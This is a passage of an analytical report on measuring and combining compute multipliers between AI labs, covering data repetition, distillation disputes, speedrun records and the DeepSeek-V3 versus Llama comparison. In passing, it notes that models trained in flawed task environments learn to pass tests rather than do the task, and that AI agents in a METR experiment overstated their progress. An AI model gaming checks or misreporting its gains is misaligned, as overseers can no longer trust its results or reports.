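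This kind of data efficiency takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models goes through the text 16 times, as the paper's rule for ensembles suggests, training takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A lab with plenty of fresh text could use that compute to train one well-balanced model on about 21 billion distinct tokens, a hundred times as many as the ensemble uses. The 3.75 figure therefore doesn't belong in a formula for compute multipliers, but it matters to a lab that has spare chips and little good text on some subject, such as advanced mathematics.

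The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. The paper reports a 17.5-fold gain. But about half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the text, before the team added more models. The run with 73 billion tokens kept its original settings, and tuning it better would probably have reduced the multiplier.

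### Repeating the text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured repetition directly. Suppose a lab has U different tokens and goes through them R times, so that it processes D = RU tokens in total. The researchers found the number of fresh tokens U<sub>eq</sub> that would give a model of the same size the same loss. The value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

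A repeated token has a value of 1 if it is as good as a fresh one and 0 if it is worthless. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The value then fell, most quickly when the model had little text relative to its size. After eight passes, repeated tokens were worth zero or less on average with 5 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 0.65 with 300 per parameter.

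To express this as a multiplier, rearrange the definition. A lab that repeats its text gets the benefit of

$$U_{\text{eq}} = D\left(\frac{1}{R} + \eta\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)\right)$$

fresh tokens. With eight passes and a value of 0.65, that is 69% of D, so a competitor with enough fresh text would have an advantage of about 1.4 at the same model size. Chai and Xiong found that the average value drops to one half after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The competitor's advantage would then be about 1.8. A lab would therefore have to repeat nearly everything about ten times before a shortage of text alone cost it close to a factor of two. That assumes the results hold for models hundreds of times larger than the ones in the experiment.

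The best number of passes over the text can depend on model size. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. This explains part of the disagreement in earlier work. The usual rule of thumb comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), that study found that up to about four passes do almost no harm, useful gains continue to about 16, and they end at 40.

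In the 2023 study's formula, repeating text can become useless but never harmful. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a separate penalty for overfitting to account for this. For 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the ordinary scaling formula gave a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When the researchers trained both models, the larger reached a perplexity of 17.7 instead of 20.4, a difference in loss of 0.14 nats with the same text and compute. Raising weight decay tenfold also cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. A lab's handicap from scarce text therefore depends partly on its model size and training settings, and in a comparison that ignores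 them, the effects of a poor training recipe may be attributed to the data.

### Data for the later stages

After pretraining, labs need data that hardly exists on the web. Experts write example answers to legal, medical or programming questions, or compare several answers and mark the better one. Engineers build task environments, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that check whether the fix works. The model attempts these tasks, and its scored attempts are used for reinforcement learning. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) lists expert-written examples and ratings among the training data of leading American developers, and names Mercor as a major supplier of training datasets to them.

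A FLOP count reflects almost none of the cost of such data. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a lab buys 100,000 expert solutions, each taking two hours to write at 100 dollars an hour. They cost 20 million dollars, and 100 full-time experts would need about a year to write them. If each solution is 2,000 tokens long, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on all of them once takes about 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. That is 31 chip hours on the chip used in earlier examples at 40% utilisation, which costs less than 100 dollars at 2 dollars per chip hour.

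Task environments use a lot of compute because the model makes many attempts at each task. If an environment's tests are faulty, the model learns to pass the tests instead of doing the task. It learns almost nothing from a task it always or never solves, since every attempt gets the same score. Better environments can therefore save compute, but a lab must first pay engineers to build and check them, which takes time.

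To measure this part of a gap, a lab could take one pretrained model and one reinforcement learning method, vary only the set of tasks, and compare pass rates on unseen tasks. If one lab has good environments for accounting work and the other has none, the second lab may never close the gap by spending more compute on the wrong tasks, so money and months would be better units for the gap than compute.

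### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs often do this with their own models; Toner notes that Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The Stanford ensembles show how distillation can distort an efficiency estimate. The researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained the ordinary way. Most of the compute went into training the teachers, but someone who saw only the student's size and its supply of real text would conclude that the lab had found a much better training recipe.

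The same thing happens when a lab trains a student model on answers from a rival's model, except that the rival pays for the teacher. The student needs less compute, fewer experts and fewer experiments because the rival has already used all three to produce good answers. The student's lab does use less compute, but this doesn't show that it has a better method, because another lab couldn't reproduce the saving without a similar teacher.

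The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made the strongest public claim about training on data taken from rival models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and write that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training. They don't estimate how much compute, money or time it saves.

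The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. At an assumed 10 dollars per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of output would cost 100,000 dollars, less than 2% of that figure. The objection therefore makes sense only if "true cost" includes part of the cost of creating the teacher model, or of the annotation and research that DeepSeek avoided. Counting these costs would be reasonable when comparing methods, but it wouldn't change how many operations the V3 run took.

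The advisory's dates are also a problem. It lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and after the V3 run with the 5.6-million-dollar figure. GPT-5 could have helped with later versions of V3, but it can't have made the original run cheaper. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough, so the mistake doesn't refute the whole claim, but it makes the advisory poor evidence about any particular training run.

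Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which leaves roughly 3 million for the other two. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with all three companies, but it can see the traffic on its own service. Like the agencies, it called distillation in general a legitimate method.

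At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Flash. So even if Anthropic failed to detect most of the traffic, Claude's outputs couldn't have replaced much of the pretraining text. But they could have replaced a lot of the expensive data for the later stages, where 100,000 good solutions make a large dataset. Just Security reports that DeepSeek's requests focused on reasoning and evaluation and in effect used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek mainly saved on annotation and research time, which a multiplier based on pretraining loss doesn't measure.

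The Chinese government rejected the advisory on 9 September. The Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies worldwide, including American ones, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused the United States of a double standard. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately reply to AP. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the advisory provided no evidence. That is a fair complaint about the size of the effect, but the ministries didn't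 offer measurements either, and describing distillation as common doesn't amount to denying that it happened.

Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave the Senate committee a more careful assessment in April 2026. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies used distillation, but that public information didn't show how much it contributed to their progress. She thought it was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they could follow American companies so quickly. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, she said, but it can't copy a whole model.

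Toner testified before the advisory came out, and the agencies may know things they haven't published, but the public evidence better supports her view. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign adds. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that a White House memo from April made a claim similar to the agencies', that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, but the article gives no figure for the fraction.

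Distillation of this kind probably had little effect on Liang's original estimate. He spoke in July 2024, before the campaigns the agencies describe, and said Chinese labs were behind in data efficiency. Training on American models' outputs would have made such a gap look smaller in later comparisons, even if Chinese labs got no better at choosing or using data.

### Adjusting an estimate for distillation

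Leaving distilled models out of the comparison works inside a lab, which knows where its own data came from. Outside analysts have no reliable list of distilled models, and recent web text contains outputs from ChatGPT and other chatbots, so few new models are entirely free of chatbot output. Leaving out only the companies accused of distillation would also distort the result, because those companies may have the most efficient methods as well as the most distilled data, and American labs distil their own models.

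Reporting a range avoids that choice. Suppose a challenger reaches the same scores as a frontier lab with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP instead of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Based on those figures alone, the challenger is twice as efficient. If it would have needed four times the compute without training on a rival's outputs, it is only half as efficient. The range then runs from a twofold lead to a twofold lag, so it doesn't show which lab is ahead. The twofold lag is also a guess, because nobody has published a test in which a large model was trained both with and without a rival's outputs.

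The third option is to add a share s of the teacher's training compute to the student's:

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = C_{\text{student}} + s\,C_{\text{teacher}}$$

If the frontier lab's model was the teacher, adding 1% of its training compute to the challenger's total raises that total by only 2%. Adding 50% brings the two labs level, and adding all of it puts the challenger at 1.5 times the frontier lab's compute. No principle determines the right share. One option is to count only the compute the teacher used to write the outputs, but generating 10 billion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes only about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than 0.1% of the student's run. Counting the teacher's full training compute is far too much, because the teacher also serves its owner's paying customers. Outsiders usually have to guess the teacher's compute as well. A fair comparison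 would also make the same correction for the frontier lab, which may have trained on text written by its own earlier models and seldom discloses how much.

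## Combining the factors into one multiplier

Liang's fourfold figure assumes that his two twofold gaps multiply. Whether they do depends on how each gap affects the loss.

### When gaps multiply

Take the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and add a gain per parameter, a, and a gain per token, q. A model with N parameters then performs like a baseline model with aN parameters, and it learns as much from D tokens as the baseline does from qD:

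$$L = E + \frac{A}{(aN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}}$$

Now write N′ for aN and D′ for qD. In these terms the formula is the same as the baseline's, so both labs need the same N′ and D′ to reach a given loss. The baseline lab has to train N′ parameters on D′ tokens, which takes 6N′D′ operations. The more efficient lab trains only N′/a parameters on D′/q tokens:

$$C = 6 \cdot \frac{N'}{a} \cdot \frac{D'}{q} = \frac{6N'D'}{aq}$$

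The compute multiplier is exactly *aq* at every loss. It equals *a* when only parameter efficiency improves and *q* when only token efficiency does, so a lab can measure the two separately and multiply the results. Under these assumptions, Liang's 2 × 2 = 4 is correct. A lab with a twofold gain in each could match Chinchilla with half the parameters and half the tokens, and therefore a quarter of the compute.

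The lab gets the full saving only if it also resizes its model. If *a* doubles but the lab keeps Chinchilla's model size and just shortens the run, the re-fitted constants imply that it cuts compute by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.

Liang's two headings don't line up with a and q, which makes double counting easy. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, credits the Muon optimiser with about 1.5 times better sample efficiency in his setting, meaning it needs fewer tokens. The formula includes that gain in q, along with any gain from better data, but Liang would presumably have counted it under training dynamics. Suppose a new optimiser cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 1.3 and better data cuts them by a factor of 2, for a combined 2.6-fold drop. If an analyst attributes the whole drop to data efficiency and then multiplies by 1.3 again for training dynamics, the total comes to about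 3.4. The analyst can avoid this by measuring the gain from data with the optimiser held fixed, and vice versa.

### Where the multiplication fails

The derivation assumes that both labs have the same exponents and the same floor E. If a change alters an exponent, its multiplier depends on compute, so no single number describes the gain. The multiplier also depends on compute if a change lowers the floor. For example, a model that can read further back in a text can predict some words that a model with a shorter context cannot. On the re-fitted curve, a floor 0.02 nats lower looks like a 1.4-fold gain at 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a twofold gain at 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> and a 4.7-fold gain at 10<sup>26</sup>.

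Two changes can also remove the same waste. Suppose loss spikes waste 20% of a lab's compute, and either a more stable architecture or a more careful optimiser would prevent them all. Each change alone gives a multiplier of 1.25. Both together still give 1.25, but multiplying the two figures would give 1.56. DeepSeek's V4 models had such an overlap, because their attention design made a clipping step in the optimiser unnecessary.

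Other changes work only in combination. Suppose a new architecture gains nothing with the old batch size, the new batch size gains nothing with the old architecture, and together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.5. A lab that adds each change separately to its old recipe measures a multiplier of 1.0 for each and predicts no combined gain. If it instead removes each change separately from the finished recipe, it measures 1.5 for each and multiplies them to predict a combined gain of 2.25.

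A shortage of text makes the compute gap from data larger than the ratio of the two labs' q values. Suppose a frontier lab needs half a trillion tokens to reach some loss, and a challenger with q half as large needs a trillion. If the challenger has only half a trillion tokens and doesn't repeat them, it can compensate with a model 2.5 times as large as the frontier lab's, and its compute gap grows from 2 to 2.5. With a quarter of a trillion tokens, the model has to be 17 times as large and the gap is 8.6. With an eighth of a trillion, no model is large enough to reach that loss. Repeating the text would reduce the effect of the shortage.

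Finally, the factors must all be measured on the same metric. A twofold gain on loss and a twofold gain on a benchmark don't combine into a fourfold gain on either. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, matched the score of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, using fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. He believes the original used 100 billion. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach of MIT warns that the saving may just reflect FineWeb-Edu's closer resemblance to HellaSwag. The original run also went through its text many times. Multiplying this three- to fourfold saving by a gain measured on loss would give a number with no clear meaning.

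### Testing the product in small models

Gundlach and his colleagues tested the multiplication directly for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time to see how much compute it saved:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
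| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model keeps track of word order) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function in the feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

The team then reverted normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. The combined multiplier predicted from the separate gains was 3.55, but the team measured 1.33. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

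The shortfall may be much smaller than these figures suggest. The team took the combined gains from fitted scaling curves, but it didn't have such curves for most of the single changes. According to a footnote, the individual training curves give a combined gain of 2.7 for the four changes, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. The 21.7 figure doesn't independently confirm the effect, because it includes the same 3.55.

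Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that the combined gain from three changes to a plain GPT-2-style model was nearly the product of their separate gains. The changes were layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of running attention on a chip). In a model with about 50 million parameters, the separate gains multiplied to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. With 110 million parameters, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80.

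A shortfall of 5% to 25% would lower Liang's fourfold gap to between 3.0x and 3.8x. This is only a rough analogy, because neither team varied the data, so neither tested whether the gains from better architecture and better data overlap.

### Multipliers that change with compute

Sanderson and colleagues divide advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They put layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the first group. The second group contains the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two more efficient forms of attention, which are sparse attention and multi-query attention (where attention heads share keys and values). When the model grew from 50 to 110 million parameters, the measured multiplier rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for multi-query attention and from 0.52 to 0.96 for sparse attention.

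This is weak evidence for dividing advances into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. At the larger size, both forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their multipliers should have been at least 1. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes also fell by about half between the two sizes. The distinction is useful, but results from two small models can't show which advances belong in which group.

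Gundlach and colleagues made a better test by training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They set the loss floor at 1.9 nats and fitted a scaling curve to each type. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. If two designs have different exponents, the ratio of the compute they need for equal loss follows a power law:

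$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\;\gamma_{\text{transformer}}/\gamma_{\text{LSTM}}\,-\,1}$$

The modern transformer's advantage grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4 nats.

This could explain a large gap in the historical record. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of only 76, even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisers. They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

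| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and tokens | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted, including 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The two sources that depend on scale make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which add when factors multiply. The extrapolation still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. However, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that selection bias may have inflated the 22,000 figure about tenfold, which would eliminate the shortfall.

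The total is very uncertain because it comes from extending the curves by about five powers of ten. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is off by 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than into tuning LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a better exponent.

The balance between parameters and tokens is a clearer case because its effect follows from a formula. Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most additional compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that parameters and tokens should grow equally fast. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the newer rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and about 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>.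 A lab that compared the two rules only in small runs would have seen no reason to switch. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this is one reason the correction took until 2022.

Labs today all train transformers, so the huge gain over LSTMs cancels out when comparing labs. Smaller differences in exponent can still matter. Between the 2017-style transformer and the modern one, the multiplier grows by only about 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as no real difference. But if the gap between a challenger and a frontier lab grew at that rate, a twofold gap measured at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be about 2.5-fold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The gap could also shrink if the frontier lab's advantage came from methods that work best in small models. A challenger that has never trained at the larger scale can't tell which will happen.

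### The NanoGPT speedrun

Labs rarely publish the individual steps behind a large multiplier. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that Jordan runs, does provide them. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can, on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. They can't change the stream of training text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they reach the target reliably. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Some early records, from Jordan's list, show what the steps look like:

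| Record | Main change | Minutes | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | New activation function, normalisation and initialisation | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 7 | Newer version of the software library | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 12 | Faster attention over much longer sequences | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 18 | Lower cap on the model's output scores | 3.4 | 1.05 |

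Each contestant builds on the previous record, so the gains always multiply to the total, even when the changes interact. But the gain credited to a change depends on when it was added. Muon contributed a factor of 1.26 when it was first added. Two later records improved it and spread its extra work over the eight chips, which raises its combined factor to about 1.6. It might have contributed less if it had been added after the other changes.

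The list also shows that token counts can be misleading. By early 2025, the training time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, and the number of training tokens had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The data hadn't changed, and the saving came from architecture and training dynamics, but an outsider who saw only the token counts might credit better data with a 14-fold gain.

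Since the chips are fixed too, better hardware can't explain any of the speedup. Gundlach estimates that faster software contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup between 2024 and 2026, and that nearly all the rest came from using fewer operations. He used AI models to estimate the operation counts, so the split is approximate. The starting code was already well optimised, which left less room for software improvements.

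Comparisons with the original GPT-2 do mix in hardware. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about 43,000 dollars, and by January 2026 Karpathy could beat its score for about 73 dollars, according to his statement as quoted by Willison (2026). That is a 600-fold drop. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes it to better hardware, software, algorithms and data together. Gundlach's figures for an earlier replication, which cost 672 dollars in 2024, make a rough breakdown possible:

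| Source of the lower cost | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper operations on newer chips, 2019 to 2024 | About 10 |
| Fewer operations, through better data and less repetition | About 3 |
| Better software and fuller use of the chips (what remains to 2024) | About 2 to 2.5 |
| All changes from 2024 to 2026, on the same kind of chip | About 9 |

Removing the hardware's contribution leaves a gain of only about 60-fold. That figure is uncertain, because the calculation uses an H100 speed about twice the chip's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit rate, the hardware factor would be about 5 and the software factor would double to about 120. The amount of computing in the original GPT-2 run is also a guess.

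It is unclear how much of the speedrun's gain would carry over to a frontier model. Jordan says that some of the methods, such as the cap on output scores, probably won't scale. When he scaled the October 2024 recipe up from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In the small model, the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Because the two ratios are measured differently, they are only weak evidence that the gain shrank at the larger size. At least one of the methods, Muon, has been used to train much larger models.

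Where the speedup came from also matters to a lab that wants to catch up. METR sorted the records by the origin of the main idea, with help from an AI model. Methods taken directly from existing papers or software gave a factor of 6.7, adapted methods gave 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6. Their product is about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. In this case, at least, work that others had already published closed most of a large gap.

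### The range around a product

Errors multiply along with the factors. Suppose each of Liang's two factors is about 2 but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The simplest way to combine such ranges is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln M = \ln a + \ln q$$

Each factor of 2 could be as low as 1.3 (2 / 1.54) or as high as 3 (2 × 1.5). If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel on average, and the logarithm of the combined error is √2 times that of a single one. The combined multiplier then ranges from 4 / 1.54<sup>1.41</sup>, or about 2.2, to 4 × 1.5<sup>1.41</sup>, or about 7. If the errors always move together, the range widens to between 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.7 and 3 × 3 = 9.

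The wider range suits Liang's estimate better. Both factors came from his impression of the same secretive rivals, so if he overrated the foreign labs in one respect, he probably overrated them in the other. Errors can also offset each other. If an analyst measures a fourfold total gap and then splits it between structure and data, overestimating one factor means underestimating the other by the same ratio, so the total is much more reliable than its parts.

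Multiplying many small gains can also overstate the total, because researchers keep the changes that looked best in a noisy test. In a later experiment, METR (2026) let AI agents search for improvements to a speedrun record from March 2026 and then retested the resulting programs. The agents' running totals had overstated their progress, and the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. If a lab adopts 30 changes that each seem to save 2% but really save 1%, it will expect a multiplier of 1.8 but get 1.35.

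A lab that can run both recipes should therefore measure the combination as well as the parts. That takes four scaling ladders: old architecture with old data, new architecture with old data, old architecture with new data, and both new. Suppose the new architecture alone gives a multiplier of 2.0, the new data alone gives 1.9, and both together give 3.2. The lab should report 3.2, which is about 16% lower than the product of the separate multipliers, 3.8, because the gains overlap.

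## Estimating another company's efficiency from public data

When a company keeps its training recipe secret, outsiders have to estimate its efficiency from the test scores and training compute of its finished models. The simplest estimate compares two models whose developers disclosed enough to work out both figures for each.

### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 five months later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 15.6 trillion tokens by the 6ND rule.

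DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, with the same software and settings:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
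| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 90.1 | 72.5 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| Loss on the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

Meta used 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, yet V3 scored higher on 22 of the 31 benchmarks compared. The simplest reading is that DeepSeek had a compute multiplier of about 11 over Meta.

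Meta's model was very close to the optimum that the company's own scaling curves predicted for this budget, which was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't need the correction that the much smaller Llama 3 8B needed in the section on data.

### Checking the compute against chip hours

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip hours for pretraining, which allows a check on the compute figure. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. The H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Putting 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP into the earlier formula for chip hours gives a utilisation of 35%.

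*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper co-authored by Liang, gives a fuller count that includes attention, at 250 billion operations per token for V3 against 222 billion by the 6ND rule. That raises V3's estimated total to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and its estimated utilisation to 39%. The paper reports a measured utilisation of 38.94%, so DeepSeek's figures for tokens, operations and chip hours are consistent. The fuller count for Llama is 2,448 billion operations per token, which lowers the gap between the two models from a factor of 11.5 to about 10.

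Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, or 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each chip. DeepSeek reached 385 trillion. At 400 trillion, Llama's training would take about 26 million chip hours, roughly ten times V3's total, so the gap in chip hours is about as large as the gap in FLOP. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and 385 trillion is only about a fifth of its chips' peak 8-bit speed.

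This kind of check can expose an impossible claim. If DeepSeek had reported a million chip hours for the same run, the implied utilisation would have exceeded 100% of the 16-bit peak. The check can't reveal work that a company leaves out of both the compute and the chip hours.

### What the elevenfold gap is made of

Much of the gap probably comes from Meta's decision to train a dense model. V3 sends each token to 9 of 257 experts, counting the shared one. The scaling law that Tian and colleagues fitted at Ant Group predicts that this design is about 6.7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Dividing 11.5 by 6.7 leaves a factor of 1.7 for everything else, including data, training dynamics and five more months of published research. Both models used far more compute than the law was fitted on, so this split is rough.

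The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Llama had the lower loss on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, by 0.006 bits per byte. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 0.017 nats. By the formula re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with Llama's parameters and tokens has a reducible loss of about 0.075 nats, which would put V3's at about 0.092. V3 would then need about three times its compute to match Llama:

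$$\left(\frac{0.092}{0.075}\right)^{1/0.178} \approx 3$$

The multiplier in DeepSeek's favour falls from 11.5 to about 4 on this measure. The estimate of 4 extrapolates the formula well beyond its data, and rounding in the published losses alone could move it anywhere between 3 and 5. The choice of test text also affects the estimate. Meta's training mix was only 8% multilingual, while DeepSeek trained mainly on English and Chinese. This difference may have helped Llama on the Pile and V3 on the Chinese exams.

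The comparison covers pretraining only. DeepSeek used another 124,000 chip hours, less than 5% of the total, to extend V3 to longer texts and post-train it. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks, so there were no discarded steps to add. Its figures exclude experiments, which are a much larger omission.

Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI points out that both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company that learns from others should need fewer experiments, and in a separate analysis Epoch AI finds that MiniMax's figures are consistent with this but Z.ai's aren't. Comparing final runs can't show which company spent less to find its methods.

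The elevenfold figure compares two training recipes from 2024. DeepSeek has since moved on to V4, and Meta's newer flagship is Muse Spark. Meta's 2024 recipe also barely changed the design of Llama and Llama 2, which Liang had called two generations behind the foreign frontier, so DeepSeek could beat Llama by a wide margin and still be well behind OpenAI.

### A regression over 809 models

Comparing many models at once gives a result that depends less on chance than comparing a single pair. In the MIT study *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of a model's score comes from compute, how much from progress that all developers share and how much from its developer's own methods. They took most of the scores from a public leaderboard run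 by the model-sharing website Hugging Face and calculated compute as 6ND.

They first rescaled each model's MMLU-Pro score so that guessing counts as zero. They then converted the score y into log-odds, the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), which is 0 at a score of 50% and 1 at 73%. Finally, they fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

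C is the training compute of model i. The period effect δ captures progress shared by all developers and takes one value for each of three periods of up to a year. The developer effect ν is the same for all of a company's models, and ε is the residual for the individual model. The researchers estimated separate effects for ten major developers and grouped the rest by size, with small developers as the baseline.

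The slope β<sub>c</sub> was 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Doubling the compute adds about 0.24, which would raise a score of 50% to 56%. Quadrupling it would raise the same score to 62%.

A developer effect has the same influence on the score as multiplying compute by some factor M. Setting β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub> M equal to ν gives

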